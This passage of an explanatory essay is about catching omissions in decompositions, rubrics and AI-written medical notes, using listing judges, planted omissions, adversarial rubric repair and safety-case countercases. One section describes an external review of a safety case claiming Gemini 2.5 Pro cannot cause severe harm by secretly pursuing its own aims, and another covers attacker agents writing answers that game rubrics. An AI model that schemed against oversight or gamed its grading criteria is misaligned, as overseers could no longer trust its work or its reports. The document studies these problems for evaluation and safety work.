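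This pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. It caught 39.7% of the clinically critical omissions. Fox and colleagues got a higher detection rate from a single prompt, written by GEPA in an earlier run, that tells the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each. When the judge had no room to reason, it couldn't follow this instruction and did no better than the plain judges. When it had room to reason, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones, and caught 58.9% of the critical omissions.

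The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note and the pipeline about 45 cents. But the single prompt returns only a score, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. The pipeline names the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, so a doctor can check it in seconds.

Most of the improvement came from judging the facts separately. When Fox and colleagues gave a plain judge the finished list but asked for one overall score, the paired score rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. A yes-or-no verdict on each fact brought it to 0.79. How the verdicts are combined matters just as much. One missing fact among 38 barely changes an average, so complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a test set kept apart from the prompt searches, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a cut-off on the average with the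 same 2.1% false-alarm rate caught 7.6%. Weighted rubric scores have the same weakness, since points for easy items can offset a fatal fault.

Both methods failed when a note had lost the main statement of a fact but still restated it elsewhere, as when the examination section no longer records a finding but the diagnosis mentions it. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged 4, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. The fact is still in the note, but in 55 of the 61 cases that Fox and colleagues built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a doctor who read only the examination section would be misled. A decomposition can have the same fault if the engineer's accuracy report mentions in passing that B's alarm is faint and no subquestion covers alarms.

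One objection to these results is that Fox and colleagues built the test notes by listing the facts in each transcript, so a judge that also lists facts may simply be repeating their procedure. They reply that a crude recipe with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts reached about the same paired score. A physician also sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where it and the best plain judge disagreed. The physician didn't know which judge had given which verdict but was one of the paper's authors, so this second reply is weaker than the first.

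The rates also changed when Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 real notes from commercial AI scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which the earlier census had found none. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions that the census had missed, but a buyer still could not rely on the rates from the constructed notes. With a stricter cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. Fox and colleagues did not look for a better cut-off for the pipeline. When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it usually named the right fact (34 times out of 45).

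### Where the list comes from

Listing first requires a source to list from. A transcript contains everything that a note about the consultation should record, but no document contains everything that matters about a pump. The hospital could use partial sources, such as recall notices, incident reports and the inventory of equipment on each ward. Someone who asked of each item in the inventory "does B have to work with this?" would reach the monitors, but would not learn that the maker is close to bankruptcy.

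If a short rule defines what belongs on a list, a better method is to have the model write the rule as a program and run it on every candidate. Chen and colleagues had small Qwen models pick out the words that fit a rule, such as "contains a double letter", from a list of 15. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measured how well their lists matched the right ones. When three of the models wrote the rule as a short program instead, and the program was run on every word, the scores rose to between 0.98 and 1.00. This method could work for a building search or a check that every component has a test report, but not for listing "every question that could change the decision to buy B", because nobody can write a program that recognizes such questions.

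Without a source or a rule, a reviewer has to write the list from memory and may forget alarms for the same reason the committee did.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 10% of decompositions have a decisive omission, and the pipeline reviews 1,000 of them with the rates it achieved on constructed notes. Of the 100 with an omission, it flags about 25. Of the 900 complete ones, it flags about 24. That leaves 951 passes, 75 of which have a decisive omission, so a pass lowers the risk from 10% to 7.9%. In general, if *p* is the risk before the review, *m* the share of omissions that the reviewer misses and *f* the false-alarm rate, the risk after a pass is:

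*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

| Reviewer | Omissions caught | False alarms | Risk after a pass | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes-or-no judge told to look for missing facts, eight votes | 42.3% | 32.1% | 8.6% | 13% |
| Listing pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 7.9% | 50% |
| Single listing prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 40% |
| Single listing prompt, critical omissions only | 58.9% | 6.2% | 4.6% | 51% |

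The last row may be the fairest comparison for omissions that would reverse a decision, since those are the ones a doctor would call critical. Even in that row, a pass only roughly halves the risk of such an omission. For a pass to lower the risk from 10% to 1%, a reviewer would have to catch about 91% of these omissions.

When the pipeline flags a decomposition, the chance of a decisive omission rises from 10% to about 50%, which easily justifies a closer look. Listing first is useful for finding some omissions to repair, but a hospital that treats a pass as approval accepts most of the original risk.

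All these figures depend on the rates for medical notes also applying to decompositions. There is no particular reason to expect that, since the rates differed severalfold even between constructed and real notes. The hospital therefore needs rates for its own reviewers.

### Planting omissions to measure the miss rate

The hospital can measure its reviewers' miss and false-alarm rates by planting omissions. Someone takes decompositions that the hospital trusts, deletes from each a subquestion that would have changed the decision, and mixes the shortened versions with intact ones. The reviewers don't know which are which. Their miss rate is the share of shortened versions they pass, and their false-alarm rate is the share of intact ones they flag. The intact ones are needed because a reviewer who flagged every decomposition would otherwise look perfect.

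Measuring the miss rate takes a fair number of cases. If reviewers catch 10 of 40 planted omissions, the best estimate of the miss rate is 75%, but anything from about 60% to 86% is plausible. If they catch 30 of 30, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%, because a reviewer with that miss rate would catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time.

Planted omissions can also test a single step of a review. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a rubric criterion during training. GPT-5.5 rewrote each answer twice, once without the content that the criterion required and once without some general statements that didn't matter. Two AI judges scored both versions.

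| Judge | Credit kept after losing the required content | Credit kept after losing general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines vary by region, and the judge gave it credit for asking. This is also a problem for the listing-first method, which depends on a judge given the right item being able to tell whether the answer covers it.

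In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content at all, and whether evidence supports the answer. Only the lowest score counts. Models trained this way scored between 6 and 20 percentage points higher on a set of medical research questions than models trained with an ordinary judge. Fan and Yoon also changed other things in the same training runs, including the wording and weights of the criteria, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the separate coverage score.

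The hospital can plant only omissions that it knows about, however many cases it uses. The committee could have deleted its question about accuracy to see whether a reviewer noticed, but it couldn't have deleted a question about alarms that it had never written. A missing accuracy question is also easier to notice, because without it the list doesn't support the conclusion. Old purchases that went wrong give a better test. The committee knows what went wrong with each one, so it can give reviewers the original list and see who asks the question that would have revealed the fault.

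### Screening with cases whose answer is known

Old cases can test the list as well as its reviewers. Chen and colleagues tried this on test suites, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. AI models wrote a suite for each of 164 programming problems, working from a short description. The suites rejected between 58% and 92% of correct programs, usually because the model had chosen a sensible input but worked out the wrong expected result.

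Chen and colleagues screened each test suite by running it once on a program they knew to be correct, and discarded the suite if it rejected that program. Among the remaining suites, wrong rejections fell to at most 5%, but only 5% to 39% of suites passed the screen, depending on the model that wrote them. For the weakest model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, a quarter of the suites that passed did so by accepting every program, right or wrong.

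Chen and colleagues then found they could repair most of the test suites they had been discarding. They ran the correct program on each input and replaced every wrong expected result with the program's output. For one Qwen model, the share of usable suites rose from 21% to 69%. Across four models, the repair produced between 3.3 and 10.6 times as many usable suites, and the weakest model gained the most. The researchers then tested the repaired suites on programs other than the one used for the repair. The suites still caught at least 94% of wrong programs and rejected 4% to 6% of correct ones.

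The other correct programs came mainly from models in the same Qwen family as one of the authors. On programs from three unrelated families, the repaired suites of three authors wrongly rejected between 7.5% and 16.1%. Some suites evidently require one programmer's incidental habits. The method also needs a correct program, which, on a new problem, may be what people are trying to write. Chen and colleagues also had models try to repair their own work by sampling ten versions of an answer key and filtering the combined list, but the result was no better overall than a single attempt.

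This screen catches suites that are too strict. A missing subquestion makes a decomposition too lenient, so a known success won't expose it. The hospital would need to test its three questions on a known failure, such as a pump that it bought five years ago and regretted. If that pump also gets a yes on all three, the list lacks whatever question would have stopped the purchase. This takes almost no effort, but it can reveal only the kinds of fault that the hospital has already experienced. Chen and colleagues considered adding a known-wrong program to their screen for weak authors, but dropped the idea once repair made it unnecessary.

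### Attacking the list before using it

If no bad case is on file, someone can invent one. RubricArmor, the system whose simple reward formula appeared at the start of this subject, does this for rubrics before training begins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a loop of AI agents:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion in the rubric and still be bad, and states what is wrong with it.
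2. A verifier grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate judge checks that the stated fault is really there and that it matters.
4. A repair agent revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks.
5. A reviewer checks that the new criteria catch the fault and that the old valid ones remain.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if several rounds in a row change nothing. In the paper's simplest example, the question is about the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric adds a check on that claim.

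Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, where one answer in each pair was known to be better. A rubric scored a point when it gave the better answer the higher mark.

| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A model writes it in one go | 70.1% |
| An attacker describes possible faults but writes no bad answer | 71.7% |
| An attacker writes an answer that passes, without trying to make it bad | 72.8% |
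| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor loop | 77.1% |

The second row is close to a plain sufficiency question, since a model reviews a rubric for possible faults. It gained less than two points on average, and the rubrics got worse on two of the nine sets, in one case falling from 74.7% to 69.1%. Yang and colleagues think that repairs for unconfirmed faults can penalize good answers. Having to produce a complete bad answer forces the attacker to be specific and gives the other agents something to check. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one group of tests, so the loop improved criteria more than it added them.

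Training on RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small Qwen models, though mostly by small margins. On one general test of Qwen3-4B, for instance, the model trained on them scored 78.7, and the best competitor scored 78.0. GPT-4.1 was the only judge in the training comparisons. Yang and colleagues note that mistakes by the agent that confirms the faults end up in the rubric, and that the loop needs many model calls for each rubric.

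In the hospital example, the attacker would have to describe a pump that is cheaper than the current one, at least as accurate and as easy to learn, and that the hospital would still regret buying. This prompt is much more specific than "is anything missing?", and a nurse given it might well think of alarms. The method works only if the attacker can imagine the fault and the judge can recognize it. If both are copies of the model that wrote the list, they may share its gaps.

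*Rubricon* (2026) addresses this risk by hiding the rubric from the reviewer. A reviewer who hasn't read "price, accuracy, training" has no reason to think that those are the only topics. A model writes a deliberately weak answer that satisfies the current rubric, and an independent reviewer who has not seen the rubric lists the answer's problems. Another model turns the valid problems into new criteria, with a warning that some may matter only for that answer.

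### Giving "these parts are enough" its own evidence

Safety engineers put the sufficiency question into the argument as a side claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend a countercase, a full argument that the system is *not* safe, preferably by a different team. A countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. They expected a team working entirely on its own to raise some irrelevant objections too. In 2020 they reported some success in training engineers with these ideas, but said the usefulness of countercases still needed evaluation.

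In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) applied the practice to an AI system. They were outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. According to the safety case, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The reviewers found that side claims were missing from the argument.

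The reviewers then worked out possible routes to severe harm themselves, because DeepMind had not published a full analysis of its own. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. As a counterexample, they cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Someone had access to a sensitive system and the ordinary controls failed, though nobody had hidden anything. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a botched software release. That example is weaker, since the reviewers count only losses above $1 billion as severe.

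The reviewers also noticed that the framework around the safety case treats human misuse and model misalignment as separate risks, which leaves out a person and a misaligned model doing harm together. A search through single items tends to miss this kind of omission.

The review took six people about four person-months, with little help from DeepMind. It shows that outsiders who build their own list can find gaps in a published argument. It doesn't show how many gaps they missed, or how often side claims prevent harm, because there was no comparison with a review that worked differently. The reviewers set out to show that the system wasn't safe, and one of them, Bloomfield, helped create the method they used. Those facts make the review poor evidence for the method as a whole, though they don't weaken the CrowdStrike example, which anyone can check.

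Once a side claim exists, someone has to decide how to handle doubts that no evidence can settle. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes the side claim "All residual risks identified" in a worked safety case for AI agents inside a company. The list of defeaters leaves open the doubt that long use of the agents may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee, and marks it as one that more evidence or better arguments can't resolve. The rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* then requires the company to either accept the doubt openly or change the system, and the company may have to take the system offline if it is already in use. Accepting the doubt openly is more honest than leaving it out, but doesn't reduce the risk.

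AI models can help write defeaters, at least simpler ones. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 reviewed a safety case for part of Baidu's self-driving software. It objected that two claims, one about design and one about operation, rested on the same testing logs, which might not cover both. The objection is sensible, but it concerns evidence already listed in the case, and a model could raise it without knowing anything about cars. It therefore isn't evidence that models find missing defeaters. The model also didn't strictly follow the form the researchers had asked for.

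### A second list from people who haven't seen the first

The hospital could give the parent question to another group, keep the committee's list from them, and compare the two lists. If the second group asks about alarms, the committee learns of the gap without anyone having to notice that something was missing. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe a suitable design from a British hospital. Two mixed teams of staff each worked out how the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin could go wrong. The researchers compared the teams' findings with observation of the work and with the hospital's incident reports, which give a partial check on what both teams left out.

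Two lists also allow a rough estimate of what remains missing, using the method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the committee finds 8 decisive questions, the second group finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second group found half of the committee's 8, so perhaps it finds half of all decisive questions, which would put the total at 12. The two lists together contain 10, so about two are still missing. The estimate depends on the groups being independent. If everyone in the hospital assumes that alarms work, neither list will include the question of whether they do, and the estimate will miss it.

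Independence is hardest to get from copies of one AI model. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write the same list of synonyms ten times with the randomness turned up, the ten lists together contained at most 55% of the right words. Combining different methods helps more than repeating one. Fox and colleagues' pipeline and single prompt flagged partly different notes, and together they flagged 84 of 112 consultations, compared with 77 for the single prompt alone. Fox and colleagues didn't report how many false alarms the combination would cause.

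None of these experiments took a decomposition with a decisive subquestion missing, asked a second group to decompose the same question, and counted how often the second group included the missing subquestion. They therefore provide no miss rate for the risk formula.

### Judging the whole answer

A reviewer can also ignore the list and ask whether the answer as a whole is good. Mahmoud and colleagues exposed the faults of rubric-trained medical answers this way, when judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. Those faults were visible in the text, since the trained answers were long, wandering and more often wrong, but omissions are not. Fox and colleagues' eight plain judges each assessed the whole note at once, and they did poorly on omissions even though they had the transcript.

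People decompose questions because they can't judge the whole, which also limits other whole-answer checks. Rebuilding the answer from the subanswers omits any defeater that the subanswers left out, and meta-debate needs an opponent who knows the missing fact.

Whole-answer judgement is more practical on a small sample. The hospital could pick 50 past purchases at random and investigate each one thoroughly, including visiting the ward to see how well the device has worked. If 5 turn out to be mistakes that every subanswer had supported, the rate of decisive omissions is about 10%, with a plausible range from 4% to 21%. This measured rate would replace the 10% assumed in the risk calculation. The sample is useful only if the hospital can eventually tell good purchases from bad ones. A supervisor who wants the same figure for an AI system's research may have no similar way to check results,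 and may not learn for years which conclusions were wrong.
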